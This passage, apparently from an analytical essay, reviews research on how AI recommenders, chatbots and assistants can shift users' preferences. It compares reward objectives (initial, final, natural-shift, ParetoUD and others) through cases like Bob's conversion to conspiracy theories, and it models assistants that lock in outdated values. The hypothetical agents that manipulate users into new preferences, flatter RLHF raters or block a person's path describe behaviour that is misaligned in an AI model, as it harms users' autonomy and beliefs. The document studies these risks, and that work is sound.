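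Most of the AI's effect faded, but about a seventh remained. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an effect lasting this long is unlikely to come from participants telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Participants had only a single conversation, however, and the researchers note that the real-world effect may depend on how often people talk to AI.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI, to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity, or, in the control group, to an AI about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, so there is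 no sign that the AI made people more generous in a lasting way.

### Choosing something and coming to like it

Recommenders also get people to choose, and choosing might affect what they want. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If answering helps form a preference, a researcher's survey can shape the preference it is meant to measure. Randomised experiments can account for this if both groups answer the same questions, because any effect of answering then cancels out when the groups are compared.

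It is harder to isolate the effect of choosing, because noisy ratings can imitate a change of preference in the free-choice experiment. Suppose someone gives two records the same score although she really likes one of them a point more. Her choices are noisy too, so she picks the one she likes more 80% of the time. When she rates them again, the record she chose will on average be ahead by

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$$

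The ratings have gone from a tie to a gap of 0.6 in favour of her choice, but her preference has not changed. Izuma and Murayama produced this pattern in simulations where the true preferences were fixed.

The remedy is to add a comparison group that rates the items twice before choosing. In the example, this group's second ratings would also favour the record they later choose by 0.6, and the choice couldn't have caused that gap because they hadn't made it yet. If people who chose after the first rating but before the second had a gap of 0.8, choosing would account for the remaining 0.2.

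The criticism casts more doubt on the size of the effect in the older studies than on the idea itself. Kanwal and Tran credit later research with finding a real effect on weak preferences. In that research, part of the change comes from reducing *dissonance*, the discomfort of having turned down something good, and part from people learning about themselves from what they chose. Kanwal and Tran also cite brain-imaging studies in which difficult choices led to lasting changes in how the brain represented the options' value. These studies need the same comparison group as studies that use ratings, since a person's brain may also have favoured the chosen option before she chose it.

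This suggests that a recommender is most likely to influence a user's preferences where its estimate of them is least certain. If a listener has no settled view about two unfamiliar bands, her first click is weak evidence of a preference and may also help create one. If the service then keeps playing the band she clicked on, each play could strengthen any slight preference she has for it.

People also persist with things because they have already invested in them. Kanwal and Tran cite a meta-analysis that found this *sunk-cost effect* to be robust in economic decisions. The effect can look like a stronger preference in a log of someone's behavior. Someone may finish a dull series because she has already watched eight episodes, and a service that counts completed episodes will infer that she loves it.

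### What moves easily, what holds, and what remains untested

The experiments on feeds and chatbots differ most in what they measured outside the system and how long they waited:

| Experiment | Exposure | Outcome outside the system | Last such measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | At most one boosted clip | None | None |
| Yu and colleagues | Two weeks of background videos | Political attitudes and beliefs | End of exposure |
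| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks of a feed | Political attitudes | End of exposure |
| Liu and colleagues | 23 minutes of videos | Policy attitudes | End of exposure |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversations of about 14 minutes | Policy attitudes and donations | 5 to 10 months later for attitudes, 4.5 for donations |

Opinions on particular policies and current events are the easiest to change, especially when people hear many arguments in a short time. They mostly drift back, at least after a single conversation. Immediate wants are probably just as easy to change. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that hunger and arousal affect how impatient people are and how they judge risks, though these effects end when the hunger or arousal does. What people watch also shifts readily with recommendations, but much of that shift reflects a change in the options they are shown rather than in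 what they want.

In the X experiment, party identity stayed stable through seven weeks of a different feed. In a University of St.Gallen summary, the researchers suggest that such identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. Kanwal and Tran describe a similar ordering, from passing wants to identities and abstract values. They also cite research suggesting that people's core values depend on the conditions they grew up in, and that a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. If so, an adult's values could look stable in every experiment of a few weeks, even if a system they had used since childhood had helped form those values.

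None of these five experiments tested whether a recommender can give someone a lasting taste for a kind of music, film or food, the change that models of preference dynamics mostly describe. Kanwal and Tran assert that a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. That may well happen, but one couldn't tell from a log of the listener's plays whether YouTube had created the taste or found one that already existed. A good test would randomly assign listeners to different mixes for several months, then let them all choose from the same catalogue on another service, first immediately and again six months later.

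Writing assistants could influence people in two ways at once, because someone who accepts a suggested sentence has read an argument and chosen to adopt it. To measure a lasting effect, researchers would have to randomise the slant of the suggestions and ask for the writer's opinion weeks later, without the assistant, to avoid mistaking its words for hers.

Companion chatbots differ even more from anything in the table. The longest exposure in those studies was seven weeks of using a feed, and the conversations with AI were between strangers about public policy. A companion chatbot may talk to someone every day for years about her own life, and she may start without a settled view of what she wants from company.

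## Which preference to serve when preferences can be influenced

Even if we knew exactly how a companion chatbot changes what a lonely user wants, we might still not know which of her preferences it should serve. Carroll and colleagues give a simpler case in which Alice, for health reasons, asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Even a perfect model of both preferences may not determine which one the assistant should act on.

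### What adding θ to the state leaves open

Including θ in the state solves the prediction problem, because the transition function then predicts how Alice's preference will change and a standard planner can take account of it. But the planner also needs a reward for each step, and the burger's reward depends on which of Alice's two preferences is used.

Real-time reward scores each step by the preference held at that step, which can give an agent an incentive to change the person. The mathematics doesn't require this choice, even though it may look like the default. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any way of scoring a whole course of states, preferences and actions, some ordinary MDP has the same optimal policies. The proof stores the entire history in the state, gives no reward until the last step and then gives the full score as the reward. An MDP can therefore represent any answer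 to the question of which preference should count, but it provides no reason to choose one answer over another.

Sometimes no choice is necessary. Let the value of a policy π, as judged throughout by one fixed preference θ, be

$$J_\theta(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(s_t, a_t) \mid \pi\big]$$

A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best for every preference the person could come to hold. For example, an AI system may be able to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. His natural preference is best served by never showing him conspiracy theories, but the preference he would have as a conspiracy theorist is best served by always showing them.

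### The reluctant poet

One answer is to use the preference the person started with, an objective called *initial reward*:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t)$$

If later preferences don't count, an agent seems to have no reason to influence them. A developer who learns a reward model from someone once and then trains a policy on it comes close to ignoring that person's later preferences.

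Carroll and colleagues show that the reasoning fails with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. Their figure for his misery is −10 per step, and the other numbers here are invented:

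| | Derek with his ambition | Derek once he is a poet |
|---|---|---|
| A day as a poet | 10 | −10 |
| A day doing something else | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that encouraging him today makes him a poet tomorrow, but also makes him dislike poetry tomorrow. If the assistant does nothing today, tomorrow he is not a poet but wants to be one. Over ten days, constant encouragement gives him nine days as a poet, which are worth 90 by his initial preference and −90 by the preferences he has on those days. Doing nothing is worth 0 either way.

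An assistant that serves Derek's initial preference will therefore make him a poet and keep him one, which replaces that preference with its opposite. The assistant gets no credit for this change, which is a side effect of giving him the life he initially wanted. The harm has no limit, since the assistant would act the same way even if each day of poetry were worth −1,000 to him as a poet.

A defender of initial reward can point out that Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. Someone who wants to swim this evening usually wants to only if she still feels like it then. Derek's ambition has no such condition, so it doesn't obviously stop counting when he loses it. This is a good reason to give the ambition some weight, but initial reward gives it all the weight, however long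 he is miserable.

Optimizing initial reward can also stop people from changing when they otherwise would, which Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, its best policy is to keep him that way. If he recovers by chance, it will try to convert him back. Fitting a new reward model every few months might not help, because a locked-in Bob would ask for the same thing again.

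A person whose preferences are locked in may never find out what else she would like. In the cooking game where a person and a robot make soup, suppose she enjoys only carrying plates but is about to bring back an onion from the far side of the kitchen. Carrying it would make her enjoy carrying onions as much as plates. She would then carry fewer plates, so a robot that serves her initial preference has a reason to block her way.

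### Judging by later or hypothetical preferences

*Final reward* uses the preference the person ends up with:

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t)$$

The argument for using a person's final preference is that people often judge better in hindsight. But this gives an agent even more reason to influence the person than real-time reward does, because it ignores objections they make along the way. In Bob's case, the agent has this incentive even with only one step, because showing him a conspiracy theory scores 100 by the preference it produces, while doing nothing scores 10.

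The same happens more slowly in the music example. For a known B-lover, always playing A overtakes always playing B after 17 days under real-time reward. Under final reward it takes only 7 days, because if she converts, her new taste also raises the scores of earlier days.

The best plan for Derek under final reward is stranger, because the assistant encourages him for nine days and stops on the tenth. He then regains his ambition and looks back with approval on nine days of poetry that he hated at the time. The formula does not distinguish a judgement improved by experience from a manufactured one, although a defender could say that hindsight should count only when experience has improved it. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF for chatbots, in which people rate a reply that may already have flattered or misled them.

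*Natural-shift reward* tries to avoid both lock-in and manipulation by asking how the preference would have developed without the system:

$$U_{\text{natural}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

Natural-shift reward works like the counterfactual repair for riggable learning processes, with the inaction policy as the default. It lets people change on their own, but Derek would have kept his ambition if nobody had encouraged him, so it treats him the same way initial reward does. It also gives no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than she would have developed alone.

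The formula is also odd in that it uses the probabilities of her possible preferences rather than the preference she actually has. Suppose a tenth of the remaining B-lovers become A-lovers each day, whatever the service plays. By day five, 34% of the original B-lovers would have changed, which is above the one-third threshold where A scores higher than B. The service then plays A to all of them, including those known to still be B-lovers. A designer could instead use how this particular person would have changed, but nobody can observe that.

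*Constrained real-time reward*, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows only policies that leave the course of the preference as it would have been:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[U_{\text{RT}} \mid \pi\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where U_RT is the total real-time reward.

This rules out influence by definition, and the agent can then serve whatever preference the person has at the time. But the approach is cautious, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy it recommends is inaction.

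A rule against influencing the preference restricts the agent even more when the agent is unsure what the preference is. A music service that doesn't know whether a listener is an A-lover or a B-lover can't risk playing A, because that might convert a B-lover. The service can never be completely certain which she is from her reactions to B, so it would have to play B forever. An A-lover would then like the music on about three days in ten instead of nine. Allowing a small amount of influence would fix this, but someone has to decide how much.

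Under *myopic reward*, the agent maximises only the reward at the present step, R_θt(s_t, a_t). This is meant to keep it from trying to shape the future, but an action that is attractive now can still change the person, as the clickbait example showed. A myopic agent is also less useful for tasks that take several steps, and if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories.

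### An ideal judge, or many judges

All these objectives take a preference from some moment in the person's actual or hypothetical history. A designer could instead choose the preference that seems right, θ*, and use it throughout:

$$U_{\text{privileged}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t)$$

Carroll and colleagues call this *privileged reward*. They connect it with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and with the older philosophical idea of an ideal observer who is fully informed and impartial. This objective is sound if the designer chooses well, but no real person can be put in such a state and asked, and correcting her ordinary answers for every bias requires an accurate model of those biases. Privileged reward can also lead the agent to move someone's preference away from θ*, as it would if θ* were Derek's ambition.

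Perhaps the assistant should weigh several preferences together. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that someone whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of her past, present and future values. Suppose Derek's ambition has weight w and the poet's aversion has weight 1 − w. Constant encouragement then scores 90w − 90(1 − w), so the assistant should encourage him only if w is above one half.

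This usefully makes the disagreement explicit, but someone still has to set the weights. Like real-time reward, it also assumes that scores under different preferences are comparable. If only the selves who come to exist have weight, an agent can raise the total by creating satisfied selves.

*ParetoUD* avoids both weights and comparisons by requiring agreement. A policy is *unambiguously desirable*, the "UD" in the name, if every preference the person could come to hold ranks it at least as high as inaction:

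$$J_\theta(\pi) \ge J_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

From these policies, the agent picks one that is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other policy in the set is better by one preference and at least as good by all the others.

In Carroll and colleagues' example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about which career is better, so the problem is normatively ambiguous, but both would think that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the system encourage either career.

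Bob and Derek have no such common ground, so ParetoUD recommends inaction for them. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend inaction often in practice, because inaction always passes the test. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, but answer that if every useful action is worse than inaction by at least one preference, this may be a reason to reconsider building the system.

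That reply is less convincing when the objection rests on a preference that only manipulation could produce. The rule covers every preference the system could bring about, even those it never would. If a mathematics tutor could make a pupil hate mathematics, its lessons would have to satisfy that hypothetical pupil too. A more persuasive tutor would therefore have fewer permissible lessons to choose from, even if it never used its ability to persuade.

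ParetoUD can also be too permissive, depending on what counts as inaction. Suppose a music service plays music to a B-lover. If inaction means silence, worth 0, both an A-lover and a B-lover would rank any music above it. Every mixture of A and B is also Pareto-efficient, because more A is always better by one taste and worse by the other. The rule therefore permits the service to play A every day and turn her into an A-lover. If inaction instead means a radio that plays A and B equally often, any other proportion is worse by one of the two tastes, so the service has to play them equally often too.

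The table compares the objectives for Bob, who begins with his natural preference, and for Derek with the numbers above:

| Objective | Preference that scores each step | Bob, over three or more steps | Derek, over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one he has at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Initial | The one he started with | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Final | The one he ends with | Convert him | Make him a poet, then stop on the last day |
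| Natural-shift | Those he might have had without the system | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The one he has at that step, with no influence allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The one he has now, for this step only | Leave him alone | Indifferent, because encouragement takes effect the next day |
| Privileged | The one the designer chose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
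| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD look best here mainly because inaction is a reasonable policy in both cases.

### Removing the credit for influence

A designer may not need to decide which preference is best if the aim is only to stop an agent from seeking influence. In the music example, playing a song can affect reward by two routes:

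playing A → what she hears → reward

playing A → θ → reward

A *path-specific objective* counts effects along the first route and ignores those along the second. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed such objectives in 2022. For the music service, this could mean scoring each play by the taste the listener would have had without the service. Converting the listener then adds nothing to the total. Carroll and colleagues therefore list this work under natural-shift reward.

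The service can still convert listeners. If it starts with a probability of 1/2 that a listener is an A-lover, the expected scores are 0.60 for A and 0.45 for B, so it plays A on the first day. A tenth of the B-lovers who hear A then become A-lovers, although the service gains nothing from converting them.

An agent can influence people even while pursuing something unrelated to them. Carroll and colleagues mention an agent rewarded only for acting randomly. A music service rewarded this way would play A on about half of all days, and after 30 days about 79% of the original B-lovers would have become A-lovers. It would earn nothing from these conversions, just like the service paid a commission for each play of A.

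Removing the incentive is still worthwhile. An agent that gains from influencing people will search for the most effective way to do it, whereas one that doesn't will influence them only by accident. The approach relies on this accidental influence being mostly harmless. According to Carroll and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues formalise this assumption as *stability*, and their own simulated recommender gives a reason to doubt that it holds in many real settings. A preference is unstable in this sense if ordinary actions tend to push it somewhere bad even when nobody is trying to. A companion chatbot that takes up someone's evenings could do this even if it isn't rewarded for making her lonelier.

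### When changing someone is the purpose

So far influence has mostly been something to avoid, but teachers, therapists and coaches are supposed to change people. Someone who learns to enjoy reading or stops craving cigarettes has a new preference, and usually a better one. Kanwal and Tran trace the case for deliberately shaping preferences to Aristotle, who thought moral education should train people's desires through habit. Democracies likewise expect schools to develop tolerance and fairness in students. Medical standards for informed consent distinguish autonomous preferences from those that coercion or illness has produced.

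There is also a political argument against taking people's preferences as they are. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who show that inequality can shape what people want from work or think they may ask for. An assistant that preserves such preferences also preserves some of the effects of inequality. On this view, inaction isn't neutral, because a rule that always compares influence with inaction favours whatever shaped the person before the system arrived.

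Good and bad influence can look identical to the agent. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but when she is energised she does, even for times when she will be tired. Her rewards in the example are exactly the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories and tiredness in place of his natural preference.

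Many people would say that the system should leave Bob alone and that the trainer should nudge Diana. The two problems have the same rewards and transitions, so no formula that uses only those can give both answers. Not everyone will share these intuitions. Diana may have a good reason for wanting to be left in peace, and the trainer would then be overriding it.

A critic can object that the model is incomplete because it leaves out whatever makes Bob's case different from Diana's. That is true, but Carroll and colleagues reply that it would be very hard to include everything morally relevant, especially as rewards. The cases seem to differ in how the change happens. Bob comes to believe false things, while Diana gets off the couch and finds that she feels better.

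### Judging how the change came about

One proposal is to ask people directly how they want their preferences to change. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, such as Alice's wish to stop craving burgers. The standard DR-MDP can express meta-preferences only indirectly, through the value people give to actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting the reward function also score transitions from one θ to another. Bob could then say directly that he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. But if he became one, he might be glad he changed, so the designer would still have to decide whether to follow his meta-preference from before or after the change.

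Kanwal and Tran's *constructive alignment* uses "meta-preferences" differently, to mean limits on what a system may do to a person while it tries to improve her well-being. They define well-being to include flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. No system can observe well-being directly, so the system maximises an estimate of it, subject to five conditions.

*Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. If someone works long hours to support her family and the work is damaging her family life, for instance, an assistant might help her revise the goal. With D_coh for the amount of disagreement at each step, the condition is

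$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

This test detects a feed that satisfies someone's cravings at the expense of her ambitions. But an agent could also pass the test by talking her out of those ambitions.

*Reflective endorsement* requires that she doesn't reject what happened when she looks back on the whole course of events, τ:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

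Here D_refl measures her dissatisfaction according to θ_T, the preference she has at the end. A hard course that she is glad to have taken would pass. So would Bob's conversion, since as a conspiracy theorist he approves of it. The objection to final reward also applies here, because the influence being judged can produce the endorsement. Kanwal and Tran mention alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a longer period. That would rule out changes that soon wear off, as most of the opinion change did in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, but not a lasting conversion.

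Asking the person beforehand helps in some cases. A student who enrols in a music course has agreed to have her taste changed, even if she can't yet know how. But Alice also agreed in advance, and she now wants her burger. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, argues that some experiences change people's values in ways they can't grasp beforehand. A person asked before such a change is therefore poorly informed, and if she is asked afterwards, the change has already shaped her answer. A designer could ask other people to judge a prediction of the change without exposing them to its cause, though their values might differ from the person's own.

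*Bounded influence* doesn't depend on anyone's approval. It compares the person's expected preference under the system's policy with her expected preference under a baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where d is a measure of distance. The condition caps both this gap at every step and its sum over all steps. The baseline need not be inaction. For a tutoring system, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor, which would allow a good deal of influence.

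As written, the formula has two weaknesses. First, it compares averages, which can hide large changes because possible shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Comparing the whole distributions, as Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence does, would fix this. Second, the cap on each step is meant to limit how quickly a preference changes, but it limits how far the preference gets from the baseline instead. It therefore allows a sudden jump that stays below the cap but eventually rejects a slow drift.

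*Epistemic integrity* requires that a system's actions not increase, in expectation, the factual error in any belief that helps form a person's preferences. This is the condition that separates Bob from Diana, because conspiracy theories add errors and a nudge to exercise doesn't. It works only because Kanwal and Tran model beliefs separately from θ. It doesn't cover preference changes that involve no facts. If a service plays A until someone who loves B comes to love A, it has told that person nothing false, so only a limit on the size of the change would stop it.

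*Empowerment under uncertainty* says that the less sure a system is of what someone wants, the more it should keep her options open, including her ability to change her mind. In the music example, this favours a mixed playlist over weeks of A, because weeks of A would leave her with a taste that can't change back.

Kanwal and Tran don't claim that these five conditions are the only correct ones. They leave the distance measures, the tolerances and the baseline for others to choose, and say that a system with more influence should meet stricter requirements. They also acknowledge that comparing with no intervention works poorly for addiction or prejudice. Their framework hasn't been tested on people. Its main advantage over a single objective is that it can treat two changes differently even when the rewards are identical.

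### Assistants in a population whose norms change

An assistant can lock in preferences without any plan to do so, just by being slow to notice that someone has changed. Tomašev and colleagues study this in a mathematical model of a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. The user's values are a vector V, the assistant's model of them is M, and E is the set of values best suited to current social conditions. For a single user, the equations are

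$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda(V - M)$$

The user learns from her surroundings at rate w, and the assistant updates its model of her at rate λ. The assistant also pulls her towards that model at rate α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they reason that people trust an assistant that closely reflects their values and are influenced by it. They note that the term usually means something else.

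If social conditions change at a constant speed v, the user eventually trails behind them by a fixed distance:

$$\|V - E\| = \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)\frac{v}{w}$$

With the paper's default values of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, and with v = 0.002, a user without an assistant trails by 0.04. This lag doubles to 0.08 when α = 0.1 and reaches 0.24 when α = 0.5. The assistant holds her back without having that goal, because it acts on a slightly outdated estimate of her preference. The estimate stays outdated because her preference keeps changing.

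She also has little reason to notice. In the model, people use an assistant less when it misunderstands them, but the distance between V and M settles at v/λ = 0.02, whatever α is. So at the default sensitivity, she still uses the assistant with probability 99.8%. The paper calls this a *trust trap* because the assistant still seems to understand her well while both of them fall behind. Flattery would make the trap worse by hiding even more of the mismatch.

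Tomašev and colleagues prove that with constant drift, a larger α always increases the total error, so the best value is as close to zero as possible. They relate this to Pettigrew's view, because an assistant that learns only from past behaviour gives all the weight to past selves. The result follows quite directly from the assumptions, since in these equations the pull towards M never benefits the user. An assistant that helped her resist a passing fad or keep a promise to herself would count only as a hindrance.

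The paper also simulates 1,000 users with 60-dimensional values. After a sudden change in social conditions, groups with a stronger pull took longer to recover, especially if their assistants also learned slowly. In one 150-step run with an extreme change at step 30, a group with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while a group with α = 0.5 remained far from the new conditions. The single-user equations suggest that the second group was only slow, not trapped as the paper describes it. With the default rates, the slowest part of the gap halves about every 32 steps for α = 0.1 and every 89 steps for α = 0.5, so the run ended too early to show a full recovery.

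When people adapt slowly, society can change more slowly too. In an extension of the model, social conditions partly follow what people already value, as when laws follow public opinion. If they follow at a rate of 0.05, conditions without assistants change at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. With assistants at α = 0.1, they change at a third of that speed. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation*. None of the rates comes from data on people, so these figures only illustrate how the model works.

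The proposed remedy is *adaptive alignment*, in which the pull weakens when a user's values are far from E and returns once she has caught up. The assistant should also update its model of her faster while the pull is weak. If only the pull changes, it will draw her back towards her former values when it returns, because the assistant still has its old model of her.

To do this, the assistant has to know E, the values that suit the times. The paper defines these as the values that bring the most utility under current conditions, and acknowledges that resisting a social change may sometimes be morally necessary. Someone who opposes a popular war has values far from E, so an adaptive assistant would support those values less just when resistance may be necessary. If a designer could tell when a person's values ought to change, the designer would already know which preference the assistant should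 serve.
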